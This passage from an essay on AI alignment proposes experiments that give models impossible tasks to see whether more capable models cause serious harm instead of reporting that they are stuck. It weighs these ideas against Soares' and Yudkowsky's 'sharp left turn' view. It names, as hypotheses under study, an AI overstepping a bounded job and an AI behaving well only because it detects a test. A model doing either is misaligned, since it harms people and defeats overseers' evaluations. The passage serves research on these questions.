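A better experiment would keep the training for restraint the same while making the model more capable. Researchers could give each model jobs that had no permitted solution, and record how often it did serious harm instead of reporting that it was stuck. If that rate stayed low as the jobs grew longer and less like anything in training, the result would support the view that ordinary good training can keep a model within a bounded job. If the rate rose with ability, or a fault that developers had removed came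 back in a stronger model trained the same way, that would be an early case of the pattern Yudkowsky described.

The tests would have to be safe but look real, which is difficult when models already produce comments about whether their surroundings are simulated. A low rate of harm would also mean little if a model behaved well only because it had detected the test.

Soares expects a sudden break, so good results up to some level of ability would not refute him. One of the two things he named that might do so was a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his reasons for expecting the break. Work like Lindsey's could contribute to that understanding. If researchers found that a model's restraint was part of the same internal process as its planning, better planning would be less likely to outpace restraint. If restraint turned out to be a separate habit that only blocked certain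 plans, his fear would look better founded.

The other was seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the levels and only hoped he would recognise them. Since March 2025, agents have gone from one-hour jobs to 27-hour jobs without a sharp left turn, but until MIRI names a level in advance, nobody can tell whether they have passed one that would count.
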